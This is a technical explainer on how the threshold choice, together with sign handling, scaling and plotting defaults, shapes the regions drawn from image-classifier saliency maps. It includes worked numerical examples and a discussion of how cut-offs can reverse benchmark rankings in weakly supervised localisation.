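# Threshold choice in saliency maps: how the cut-off shapes what a highlighted region says about a classifier

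## What is a highlighted region, and where does the cut-off enter?

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes an image and returns a number, called a class score, for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat", "boxer" or "airliner". A final step, the softmax, usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the largest probability is the prediction. This output does not show which part of the image mattered.

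A saliency map is an array with one importance score per pixel, or per patch of pixels, for one class score of one image. A photograph of a cat and a dog can therefore have one map for "tiger cat" and another for "boxer". Researchers sometimes print the whole array as a heatmap, but often they want a region, such as an outline around the cat or a box around a shadow on a lung. To get one, they pick a value, the cut-off, and keep the pixels whose scores reach it. These pixels form the retained region, so the cut-off determines how far down the map's ranking of pixels the region extends.

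### Where the scores come from

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the first gradient maps for deep networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They used a single backward pass through the network to compute how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in every pixel. A colour pixel has three such derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they took the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. These maps have the full resolution of the image but tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

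Class activation mapping, or CAM, starts deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks in which the class score is a weighted sum of the totals of these grids. Applying the same weights cell by cell gives the map

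$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y),$$

where $f_k$ is feature map $k$ and $w_k^c$ its weight for class $c$. The cells of the map add up to the class score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with other final layers: they take the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, average it over the grid, and use that average as the weight.

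LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin present in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the classifier's internals. A standard segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels, records the classifier's probability for the class each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original image. Each superpixel's coefficient in that model is its score, which all its pixels share. The segmentation therefore fixes the possible shapes of a highlighted region before the classifier processes any altered image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) makes the same distinction for document images, where segmentation defines the regions and the fitted model assigns their scores.

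### From map to region

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate Grad-CAM with a map for "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the map begins as a grid of 14 by 14 cells, or 196 numbers.

Some of these numbers may be negative, and the first step is to decide what to do with them. Selvaraju and colleagues set them to zero because they reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other classes, such as the dog. Their localisation error for the top predicted class (the share of images in which the class or its box is wrong) rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without this step. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values instead, which treats a pixel that lowers the score the same as one that raises it. Ribeiro and colleagues highlighted only the superpixels with positive weight.

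Upsampling then stretches the 196 numbers over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell covers a block of 16 by 16, and interpolation fills in the values between. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, while *CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025), a system for locating disease in chest X-rays, uses the smoother bicubic kind. Some networks produce only a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers more than a thousand pixels. Some papers also blur the map before resizing it, as *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) does. The soft, rounded edge of a typical CAM patch comes mostly from the upsampling step, since the network itself produced nothing at that resolution.

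Scaling to the range from 0 to 1 follows. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *MinMaxCAM*, give the usual formula, which subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range:

$$\tilde M = \frac{M-\min M}{\max M-\min M}.$$

Other authors divide by the maximum. This gives the same result as min–max scaling if the smallest value is zero, which is normally the case for Grad-CAM after negative cells are set to zero. The results can differ greatly for plain CAM. Suppose a map runs from −5 to 10. A cut-off of 0.2 corresponds to a raw value of 2 when dividing by the maximum, but −2 under min–max scaling, so the min–max region also includes every pixel between those values. Readers therefore can't determine the region from a reported cut-off of "0.2" without the scaling formula. Scaling also removes information about the map's overall strength, because the top pixel gets a 1 whether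 the class had strong support or almost none.

The cut-off then divides the pixels into kept and dropped. The kept pixels may form several separate patches, and many procedures keep only some of these. Zhou and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the largest connected patch. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026), which presents a method for models that answer questions about images, ranks the patches by their total saliency and keeps the top few. If a figure shows a single highlighted patch, that may be because the procedure allows only one. Finally, software draws an outline or a rectangle, and a rectangle generally includes pixels in its corners that fell below the cut-off.

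The classifier supplies only the activations and gradients behind the 196 numbers. The treatment of signs comes from the method's design or from a plotting function, and interpolation and scaling are usually software defaults. A person types in the settings for the cut-off and the tidying, or copies them from an earlier paper. A method may also apply its own cut-off before the user applies one. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) describes a method that removes weak activations as noise before it builds the final map, with a recommended level of about 10%.

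### Three kinds of cut-off

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the pixel scores after the choice of sign, none of them negative. Authors fix the cut-off in three main ways.

A relative cut-off is a fraction $a$ of the map's own maximum (or, after min–max scaling, of its range). It keeps pixel $i$ if

$$s_i \ge a\cdot\max_j s_j .$$

An area cut-off keeps a fixed share $p$ of the map's $n$ pixels by selecting the $pn$ pixels with the highest scores. The cut-off value is the lowest score among them. In superpixel maps, many pixels have the same score, so it may be impossible to keep exactly that share.

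A mass cut-off keeps a fixed share $m$ of the total saliency. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$, it keeps the first $k$ pixels, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{(j)}\ \ge\ m\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j .$$

An example with ten pixels is enough to show how the types of cut-off differ. Let the saliency scores be A 1.00, B 0.70, C 0.40, D 0.30, E 0.18, F 0.16, G 0.11, H 0.08, I 0.05 and J 0.02, which sum to 3.00. The cut-off settings below all occur in published work.

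| Rule | Resulting cut-off | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, 0.2 of the maximum | 0.20 | A, B, C, D |
| Area, top 10% | 1.00 | A |
| Mass, 60% of the total | 0.40 | A, B, C |

The ranking is the same in every row, so the smaller regions are contained in the larger ones. A change in one pixel's score also affects the rules differently. If A rises from 1.00 to 2.50 and the other nine scores stay the same, the relative cut-off rises to 0.50 and drops C and D, while the mass cut-off drops only C. The area cut-off still keeps A, as it would for any ten scores with A on top, even if they were nearly equal.

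Some authors prefer to compute the cut-off from the map. The best-known way is Otsu's method, an old image-processing tool that tries every possible cut-off and selects the one that makes the scores within each of the two groups, kept and dropped, vary as little as possible. *No Masks Needed* (2025) applies it to medical images, on maps from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Otsu's method suits a histogram with two humps. Rules of this sort often fail when background dominates and the histogram has one hump and a long tail, as in many saliency maps. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* uses an "elbow" rule, which sorts the scores, draws a straight line from the lowest to the highest, and cuts where the curve of sorted scores lies farthest from the line.

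Otsu's method and the elbow rule both set the cut-off without a number from the user, but the user still has to choose a rule, and that choice changes the highlighted region. On the ten pixels, Otsu's method keeps two (A and B) and the elbow rule keeps five (A to E).

### The values in use, and the reasons for them

The most widely copied cut-off is the 20% used by Zhou and colleagues. They kept pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, took the largest connected patch and drew a box around it. They called this a simple technique and gave no reason for the 20%. On the test images of the ImageNet localisation benchmark, they also tried a different procedure because it had helped on validation images. It used a tight box and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third. With the same network, the error over five guesses fell from 42.9% to 37.1%. Even so, later papers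 adopted the plain 20% cut-off. Wang and colleagues list six papers, including the original, that use it as a pre-set value.

Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum for their Grad-CAM boxes, again without giving a reason. In the ten-pixel example above, raising the cut-off from 15% to 20% reduces the number of kept pixels from six to four.

Chest radiology has its own convention. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) introduced a large public collection of chest X-rays, later extended under the name ChestX-ray14, and a procedure for locating disease. The procedure scales each heatmap to the range 0–255, cuts it once at 60 and once at 180 (0.235 and 0.706 on a 0–1 scale), and draws a box around every isolated patch in either result. The paper defends this "ad-hoc" rule only briefly, calling it "sufficient" because the heatmaps had simple intensity distributions. Statheros and colleagues point out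 that nobody fitted these levels to the model or the data. Their survey lists five earlier methods with a stated rule for turning chest X-ray maps into regions. One keeps the top 10%, the others use fixed levels between 0.118 and 0.730, and none had its rule fitted on validation images.

Area cut-offs are common when the aim is display. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) scores whole segments of an image by their attribution per unit of area and adds them in order of rank. Its opening figure compares the method with Integrated Gradients at 5% of the image area, and the caption gives no reason for choosing 5%. Another figure uses 3% and 10%, and there the choice changes the content of the explanation, because the region covers one goldfinch at 3% and two at 10%. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) still uses the 5% display, for an XRAI map of a skin lesion.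 In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues also selected the top 5% of pixels, but only as a seed from which a colour-based segmentation grew the region. They reasoned that the map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so a plain cut-off would miss the rest. This is a good reason to distrust a plain cut-off, but it doesn't explain the choice of 5%.

Other fields use other cut-offs. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) cuts Grad-CAM maps at their median, so the region fills about half of the X-ray whatever the network has learned. A mass cut-off of 60% is common for attention maps. These maps record how strongly one part of a vision transformer draws on each image patch and, unlike saliency maps, need not refer to any class score. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) uses the 60% cut-off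 for its pictures, and *Teaching Matters* (2022) adopts it from the earlier work on DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels.

Papers that justify their cut-off nearly always do so on the grounds that the resulting region matched the object. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), a paper on radar images, chose 45% of the maximum because the boxes looked satisfactory. At 30% the box took in too much background, and at higher values it covered only part of the target. *Inter- and Intra-image Refinement for Few Shot Segmentation* (2025) chose 0.7 by segmentation score. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), a study of brain tumours, fitted a percentile to each scan by comparison with the true tumour mask. The best value ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile, so the region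 covered between 29% and 4% of the scan. This is a sensible way to find tumours, but it requires scans on which someone has already marked them. Choosing a cut-off this way optimises localisation accuracy, the overlap with a human annotation, and leaves open whether the pixels inside the region are the ones that drive the classifier.

### What a plotting default does first

A user who never sets a cut-off still gets a processed map. Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining neural networks, has a standard function for drawing image attributions, and its source code shows how the function turns raw scores into a picture.

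The function first adds up each pixel's colour channels, so a pixel with a gradient of +3 in red and −3 in green scores 0 and disappears from the map, although it would score 3 under the rule of Simonyan and colleagues. By default, the function then takes absolute values, so evidence for and against the class appears in the same shade of blue. Finally, it clips the highest scores using an outlier parameter, which is 2 by default and works as a mass rule. The function finds the group of highest scores that together hold 2% of the total saliency, divides all other scores by the smallest score in that group, and sets every score in the group to 1.

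The clipping is useful because one extreme pixel would otherwise leave the rest of the picture almost blank, but it also changes which pixels a later cut-off keeps. Suppose a map has one pixel at 10, a hundred at 4 and 590 at 1, so that the scores sum to 1,000. Dividing by the maximum gives scaled scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and a relative cut-off of 0.5 keeps one pixel. Under Captum's default, the divisor is 4, the scaled scores are 1, 1 and 0.25, and the same cut-off keeps 101 pixels. A cut-off of 0.2 keeps 101 pixels when dividing by the maximum and all 691 under Captum's default.

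Users who know about the clipping can reduce it or turn it off. Captum prints a warning when the divisor is below 0.00001, because scaling a map of near-zero scores can mislead, but it still draws the map, stretched over the full range of colour.

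## How does the region shrink or grow as the cut-off moves?

The area curve describes the size of the highlighted region for every cut-off at once. For a map of $n$ pixels with scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, it gives the share of the image that a cut-off $t$ retains:

$$A(t)=\frac{\text{number of pixels with } s_i\ge t}{n}.$$

As in the ten-pixel example above, the region at a higher cut-off always lies inside the region at a lower one. So when the cut-off falls, new patches can appear and existing ones can merge, but no patch can split.

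Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 adds the pixels with scores between those two values. The curve is therefore steep where many pixels have similar scores and flat where few do. In the ten-pixel example, any cut-off from 0.71 to 1.00 keeps the same single pixel, while lowering it from 0.20 to 0.10 adds three.

All three kinds of cut-off can be found on this curve. With a relative cut-off, the user picks $t$ and the curve gives the area. With an area cut-off, the user picks the area and the curve gives $t$. For a mass cut-off, the share of the total saliency inside the region is

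$$m(t)=\frac{t\,A(t)+\int_t^1 A(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 A(u)\,du},$$

because every retained pixel contributes at least $t$, and the integral in the numerator adds up what the pixels have above that level.

### A single smooth peak

Suppose the map is one smooth bump in the middle of the image, with the score $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$ at distance $r$ from the centre. The score is at least $t$ wherever $r^2\le 2\sigma^2\ln(1/t)$. The region is a disc, and its area in pixels is

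$$\pi r^2 = 2\pi\sigma^2\ln(1/t).$$

With $\sigma=30$ on a 224 by 224 pixel image, the factor $2\pi\sigma^2$ is about 5,655 pixels, or 11.3% of the image. For this shape, the mass formula reduces to $m(t)=1-t$, apart from a negligible tail beyond the edges.

| Cut-off | Radius of the disc | Share of image | Share of total saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 pixels | 2.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 35 pixels | 7.8% | 50% |
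| 0.2 | 54 pixels | 18.1% | 80% |

Two authors could publish the regions in the first and last rows for the same classifier and image, and one region would be seven times as large as the other. Popular settings also produce regions of different sizes. The 60% mass cut-off used for attention maps corresponds to $t=0.4$ here and keeps 10.3% of the image, while the 20% rule of Zhou and colleagues keeps 18.1%.

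The formula also shows that changing the cut-off can offset a change in width. Halving a bump's width quarters the region's area at the same cut-off, but a lower cut-off can restore it. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) use this in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. Their task is to find objects with a classifier trained only on image labels, and as a baseline they use a Gaussian bump at the image centre, regardless of what the image shows. Because they try every cut-off, the bump's width does not affect its score.

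When a map has more than one peak, the number of patches also changes with the cut-off. For example, two bumps 80 pixels apart, each with $\sigma=20$, with heights of 1 and 0.6, produce one patch at cut-offs above 0.60. A second patch appears just below 0.60, and the two merge at about 0.21, the height of the saddle between the bumps. A box drawn around only the largest patch is 70 pixels wide at a cut-off of 0.25 and 145 pixels wide at 0.20. The curve $A(t)$ changes smoothly through the merger, so the area alone does not show that the box is about to double in width.

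### One outlier pixel

Suppose one pixel, anywhere in the image of the single bump with $\sigma=30$, is raised to twice the height of the peak. The other 50,175 raw scores are unchanged, but dividing by the new maximum halves their normalized values. A cut-off of 0.5 now corresponds to a raw score of 1, which only the raised pixel and the tip of the bump can reach, so the region shrinks from 7.8% of the image to almost nothing. A cut-off of 0.2 corresponds to a raw score of 0.4, and the region shrinks from 18.1% to 10.3%.

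If an outlier is $k$ times as high as the peak, the area becomes $2\pi\sigma^2\ln(1/(kt))$, provided $kt$ is below 1. The region loses $2\pi\sigma^2\ln k$ pixels at any cut-off in that range, or 7.8% of the image when $k=2$.

The outlier again hardly changes the region under an area cut-off, since it displaces only one of the roughly 5,018 pixels in the top 10%. The region is nearly as stable under a mass cut-off here, since the outlier adds about 2 to a total of 5,655. A mass cut-off would be more sensitive to the outlier on a map with very few bright pixels.

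Outliers of this kind are common in gradient maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average. They capped the scores at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of pixels exceed, for the same reason that Captum clips its maps. SmoothGrad itself reduces noise by averaging the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image.

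### Scaling rules and what they resist

Four scaling rules recur in the work on locating objects with class activation maps. Max scaling and min–max scaling came up earlier. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, compare them with two rules that use percentiles. "Percentile as a standard for thresholding", or PaS, starts like min–max scaling but divides by the 90th percentile instead of the maximum:

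$$\tilde M=\frac{M-\min M}{P_{90}(M-\min M)}.$$

Their own rule, inferior value removal or IVR, works on the other end of the range. It subtracts a percentile $P_p$ in place of the minimum, and then divides by the maximum of what remains:

$$\tilde M=\frac{M-P_p(M)}{\max(M-P_p(M))}.$$

| Scaling | One very high pixel | One very low pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Region shrinks | No effect |
| Min–max | Region shrinks | Region grows |
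| PaS | Almost no effect | Region grows |
| IVR | Region shrinks | Almost no effect |

For the bump, a cut-off of 0.5 under PaS with the 90th percentile keeps 17.8% of the image with or without the high outlier. Capping at the 99th percentile keeps 8.8% in both cases, which is much closer to the 7.8% kept from the clean map under max scaling. A low percentile therefore resists outliers but also enlarges the region when there is no outlier to remove.

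A low outlier can distort the region more than a high one. If one pixel in the bump map falls to −0.25, min–max scaling raises the empty background from 0 to 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.2 keeps every pixel except the outlier. Max scaling leaves the region at 18.1%.

Kim and colleagues found that some of their maps of bird photographs had a dark patch of unusually low values, and min–max scaling brightened everything around it until the box took in nearly the whole picture. For one network on the bird data, almost every image whose map had a minimum below −0.07 failed the localisation test under min–max scaling. PaS made the background brighter still, because it subtracts the same minimum and then divides by a smaller number.

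None of these rules changes the ranking of the pixels, although any rule that caps the top scores turns some of them into ties. For a single image, any region produced by changing the scaling could therefore also be produced by changing the cut-off. Scaling matters when one cut-off is used for many images, because each image has its own minimum and maximum. On the bird photographs, Kim and colleagues found that plain CAM's mean localisation accuracy was 61.1% under min–max scaling, 62.4% under max scaling, 60.2% under PaS and 64.3% under IVR, even though each rule was given its own best cut-off. On OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs where the minima varied little, max scaling did best. Kim and colleagues also had to choose the percentile for IVR using images with known object positions.

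Papers do not always report the rule that was actually used. Choe and colleagues compared papers with their code and found that the paper for CutMix, a training method that pastes patches of one image into another, gave a cut-off of 0.15 with max scaling, while the code used the same cut-off with min–max scaling. The paper for another method did not discuss the rule at all, and its code used min–max scaling with a cut-off that depended on the network.

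Min–max scaling remains in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods on two families of image classifier, applies it to every heatmap after taking absolute values. This removes the problem of low outliers, since no score can then be negative. But it also turns a strongly negative pixel into a strongly positive one, which can shrink the region as a high outlier does.

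### Maps that change in jumps

The area curve of the bump is smooth because neighbouring pixels have slightly different scores. In a LIME map, all pixels of a superpixel share one score, so they enter or leave the region together and the area curve is a staircase. Each step occurs at the score of one superpixel, and its height is that superpixel's share of the image.

Suppose five superpixels have positive scores, scaled to 1.00, 0.55, 0.48, 0.21 and 0.19, and cover 3%, 6%, 14%, 9% and 20% of the image. A cut-off of 0.50 keeps 9% of the image, and a cut-off of 0.45 keeps 23%. The region stays at 23% until the cut-off falls below 0.22. Lowering the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.15 then expands the region from 32% to 52%, because a large piece of background with a weak score is added all at once. The size of that jump depends on how the segmentation algorithm divided the image.

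Without interpolation, the region in a class activation map would also grow in steps. In a map of 7 by 7 cells, each step would add at least one cell, or about 2% of the image. Interpolation produces the smooth growth that a user sees when dragging a slider.

Tied scores can also make the choice of percentile seem unimportant. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose a method that blocks weak signals at each layer as they pass back through the network to the image, with the cut-off set at a chosen percentile. The maps barely changed between the 20th and the 80th percentile. They suspect that most of the scores at each layer are exactly zero, in which case all of those percentiles give a cut-off of about zero. This cut-off applies inside the network rather than to the finished map, but an area cut-off would behave the same way on any map that is mostly zeros.

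### How real maps distribute their scores

In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured how close real pixel-level maps are to the smooth bump. Their main example is a photograph of a fireboat spraying water, which GoogleNet labels correctly. They computed a map with Integrated Gradients and displayed it with brightness proportional to the score and the highest score at full brightness. The display showed some of the water jets on the left, while the jets on the right and the boat stayed dark.

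The reason is that most of the attribution lay in a long tail of pixels too faint to see. The display looked much like a picture of the top 500 pixels alone, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Attribution was similarly spread out over 63 images and three methods, where a viewer would have had to see around 150,000 of about a million pixels to take in 80% of it. The methods were Integrated Gradients; Gradient × Image, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value; and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

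The bump with $\sigma=30$ has 80% of its saliency in 18% of the image, and these maps have it in a similar area, about 15%. They differ much more in their brightest pixels. The brightest 500 pixels per million hold 7.7% of the total saliency in the fireboat map, but would hold about 0.4% in the bump. The fireboat map has a few very sharp spikes on top of a broad, low spread, and a relative cut-off is scaled to the height of those spikes.

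Sundararajan and colleagues say that a display should have coverage, meaning that it should make a large fraction of the important features visible. Because features are hard to count, they count pixels instead. To measure how far the fireboat display fell short, they went down the ranking until the pixels held 75% of the positive attribution. The maximum attribution was about 25 times that of the last pixel included. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, that pixel gets a level of about 10, which the eye can't tell from black. So even a complete heatmap with no stated cut-off has one in practice, in this case somewhere above 4% of the maximum.

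Their simplest fix is to clip the scores at the 99th percentile, so that the top 1% of pixels all get full brightness and the rest spread out over the remaining levels. The ratio falls from 25 to 5. The scaled score of the pixel that completes the 75% rises from 0.04 to 0.2, and its brightness is now about 50, which is visible. The common 20% cut-off would have left out much of that attribution before clipping, but now keeps about three quarters of the total.

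Clipping brings the fireboat map's ratio close to the bump's ratio of 4. It also erases the differences among the top 10,000 or so pixels, which are now tied, so no cut-off on the clipped map can produce a region smaller than 1% of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this as a trade-off between coverage and what they call graphical integrity, the principle that a pixel with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. On a retinal photograph, the clipped display showed many small haemorrhages that the unclipped one omitted, but in their comparison with ophthalmologists, heavier clipping also tended to highlight irrelevant features.

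More recent measurements show how much the distribution depends on the method. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) study video classifiers, whose maps have one score for each patch of each frame. They measure the smallest share of patches, across all frames, that holds half of the total attribution.

| Map | Cells holding half the attribution |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 29% |
| Layer-CAM | 17–18% |
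| Integrated Gradients | 11–12% |
| MambaLRP | 7–9% |
| READ | 2–3% |

The ranges cover three video collections. Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, MambaLRP passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, and READ is the method the paper introduces. For the same clip and classifier, a 50% mass cut-off would give a region several times larger with Layer-CAM than with READ. The figures are for video and shouldn't be applied directly to still images, but the methods differ enough to make a shared cut-off doubtful anywhere.

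Some of the concentration comes from READ's design. The method scales down the score of any cell on which different layers of the network disagree, and it ignores all but the strongest channels in each layer. Trędowicz and colleagues say these two steps make the maps sparse. They also warn that concentration does not show that a map is faithful.

The selected cells also differ in arrangement. With an area cut-off of one sixteenth, 45% to 51% of the cells that Integrated Gradients selects have at least one selected neighbour, compared with 86% to 90% for READ. About half of the Integrated Gradients region is therefore isolated cells, which a procedure that keeps only the largest patch would delete. A high percentage does not show that a region is good, because a fixed blob in the centre of the frame, which has nothing to do with the classifier, scores 100%.

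### The crowd near zero

Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021), in *F-CAM*, plotted the values of ordinary class activation maps over the test images of two collections, the bird photographs and OpenImages, with three networks. In each case the values formed a single peak close to zero, with no second peak for the object and so no gap in which to put a cut-off.

Because so many pixels have values near zero, the area curve is steepest there, and a small change in a low cut-off adds or removes many pixels. Changing the cut-off by $\Delta t$ moves the region's boundary by roughly $\Delta t$ divided by the slope of the map at that point, so the boundary moves far on a nearly flat background. For the bump, lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75 moves the edge of the disc outwards by 3 pixels, while lowering it from 0.06 to 0.01 moves the edge by 20 pixels and increases the region from 32% of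 the image to 52%.

Belharbi and colleagues measured localisation accuracy rather than the boundary itself. On the bird photographs, CAM worked only for cut-offs near zero, and its accuracy fell to zero as the cut-off rose. The cut-off that gives the best boxes is therefore often in the range where the region is least stable. It also produces boxes that include parts of the image where the heatmap shows no visible colour, so a reader comparing the two will have trouble seeing why the box is so large.

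Pixels in this range come from both the object and the background. According to *CREAM* (2022), another paper on locating objects, the less distinctive parts of an object have CAM values that can't be told apart from those of the background. Lowering the cut-off therefore brings in both the bird's body and the branch behind it.

The best cut-off can differ from one image to the next. Lee, Kim and Shim (2022), in *Threshold Matters in WSSS*, used the true object outlines to find the best cut-off for each training image in a standard segmentation collection, and found that it varied widely, even among pictures of dogs. Their explanation is that the class score depends only on the total over the cells, so very different maps can have the same score. Suppose that one map has two cells at 6 and eight cells at 1, and another has ten cells at 2, with zeros elsewhere. Both total 20, so the classifier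 is equally sure of both images. A relative cut-off of 0.20 keeps two cells of the first map and ten of the second, while a cut-off of 0.15 keeps ten of each. The radar study *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* also found that the best of three cut-offs changed between images.

If a map had only two levels, one for the object and one for the background, any cut-off between them would give the same region. Lee and colleagues train a second network to produce maps close to this, and Belharbi and colleagues do something similar with a decoder, an added network that turns the coarse map into one at full resolution. The resulting map's values have a second peak near one, and its boxes are much less sensitive to the cut-off. But the decoder is trained on pixels that Otsu's method marked as object in the original CAM, with a sample of the lowest-scoring pixels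 as background. The map therefore still depends on a cut-off used to prepare the training data, which a user can't change with a slider.

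## Can the cut-off decide which explanation method looks better?

Researchers often compare explanation methods by localisation accuracy, which measures how much the highlighted region overlaps an object that a person has outlined. The cut-off affects which pixels are in that region, so changing it can change the methods' scores and which one ranks first.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. For a retained region $R$ and an annotated region $G$,

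$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R\cup G|},$$

where the bars stand for area. IoU is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't touch. Many benchmarks replace both regions with boxes and count an image as correct if the IoU of the boxes reaches a pass mark, usually 0.5.

A region much larger or smaller than the annotation can't have a high IoU, wherever it lies. Suppose the region $R$ has $\rho$ times the area of the annotation $G$. If $\rho$ is greater than 1, the IoU is at most $1/\rho$, because the intersection can't be larger than $G$ and the union can't be smaller than $R$. If $\rho$ is less than 1, the limit is $\rho$ itself. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew boxes from plain CAM at a relative cut-off of 0.5, and the median box had 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's box. A box that large can't exceed an IoU of 0.17.

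The cut-off can reverse a ranking even when both saliency maps are simple smooth bumps. Suppose the object is a disc with a radius of 35 pixels, and two methods each produce a bump centred on it, a narrow one with $\sigma=20$ and a wide one with $\sigma=30$.

| Cut-off | IoU of the narrow map | IoU of the wide map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Best for each map | 1.00 (at 0.22) | 1.00 (at 0.51) |

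Both maps rank the pixels in the same order, by distance from the centre, so neither locates the object better. The narrow map would still score clearly higher on a benchmark with a fixed cut-off of 0.2, while the wide map would score higher with a cut-off of 0.5.

### Progress that disappeared in 2020

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argued that something similar had happened across a line of research. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups published training methods meant to spread CAM's maps beyond the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. For example, Hide-and-Seek removes random patches from the training images, and ACoL trains a second branch of the network to recognise the object without the area the first branch relied on most. The share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from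 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird photographs.

Most of these papers used a cut-off at or near 0.2, while others tuned theirs, in one case by looking at a few example images. At a fixed cut-off, a more spread-out map gives a larger region. If CAM's region was too small at 0.2, a new method with a more spread-out map scores higher even if its map separates object from background no better than CAM's.

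Choe and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that need no cut-off fixed in advance. MaxBoxAcc is for images with annotated boxes. The evaluator takes the map for the image's true class, whatever the classifier predicted, and applies min–max scaling. For a given cut-off $\tau$, the evaluator keeps the pixels that reach it and draws a tight box around the largest connected patch. The image counts as correct if this box and the annotated box $B$ have an IoU of at least $\delta$, normally 0.5. Over $N$ images with maps $s^{(n)}$, the share of correct images is

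$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),B^{(n)}\big)\ge\delta\right].$$

The evaluator repeats this for every cut-off and reports the highest result:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta)=\max_{\tau}\ \mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta).$$

Each method gets its own best cut-off, but that cut-off has to serve all the test images.

PxAP, or pixel average precision, is for images with pixel-level outlines. At each cut-off, precision is the share of retained pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the region includes. Both counts run over all test images together. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision, and PxAP is the area under the curve of one against the other:

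$$\mathrm{PxAP}=\sum_{l}\mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big).$$

In the ten-pixel example, suppose the object consists of pixels A, B and D. Precision is 1 when A enters the region, 1 when B enters, and 3/4 when D enters, because the background pixel C came in before it. Each of the three adds a third to recall, so PxAP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. For a single image, PxAP depends only on the order of the pixels, so it would be the same if C's score were 0.69 instead of 0.40.

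Choe and colleagues compared CAM and five later methods using three networks and three image collections. They tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images, trying 30 random settings for each. The table shows CAM's score in percent, averaged over the networks, and each later method's difference from CAM in percentage points. Scores are MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and the bird images, and PxAP for OpenImages.

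| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

The largest mean gain over CAM was 0.2 points. Differences on single networks were larger but went in both directions. On the bird images, Hide-and-Seek gained 5.2 points with one network and lost 4.4 with another. The bump at the image centre, which doesn't depend on the image's content, averaged 52.3%, so all of these methods find objects to some extent.

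These results don't isolate the effect of the cut-off, because the re-evaluation also equalised tuning and training time and no longer required the classifier to predict the right class. Some of the earlier gains had come from better classification. The more direct evidence is a plot of box accuracy against the cut-off on ImageNet, where the methods' curves peak at different cut-offs but at similar heights.

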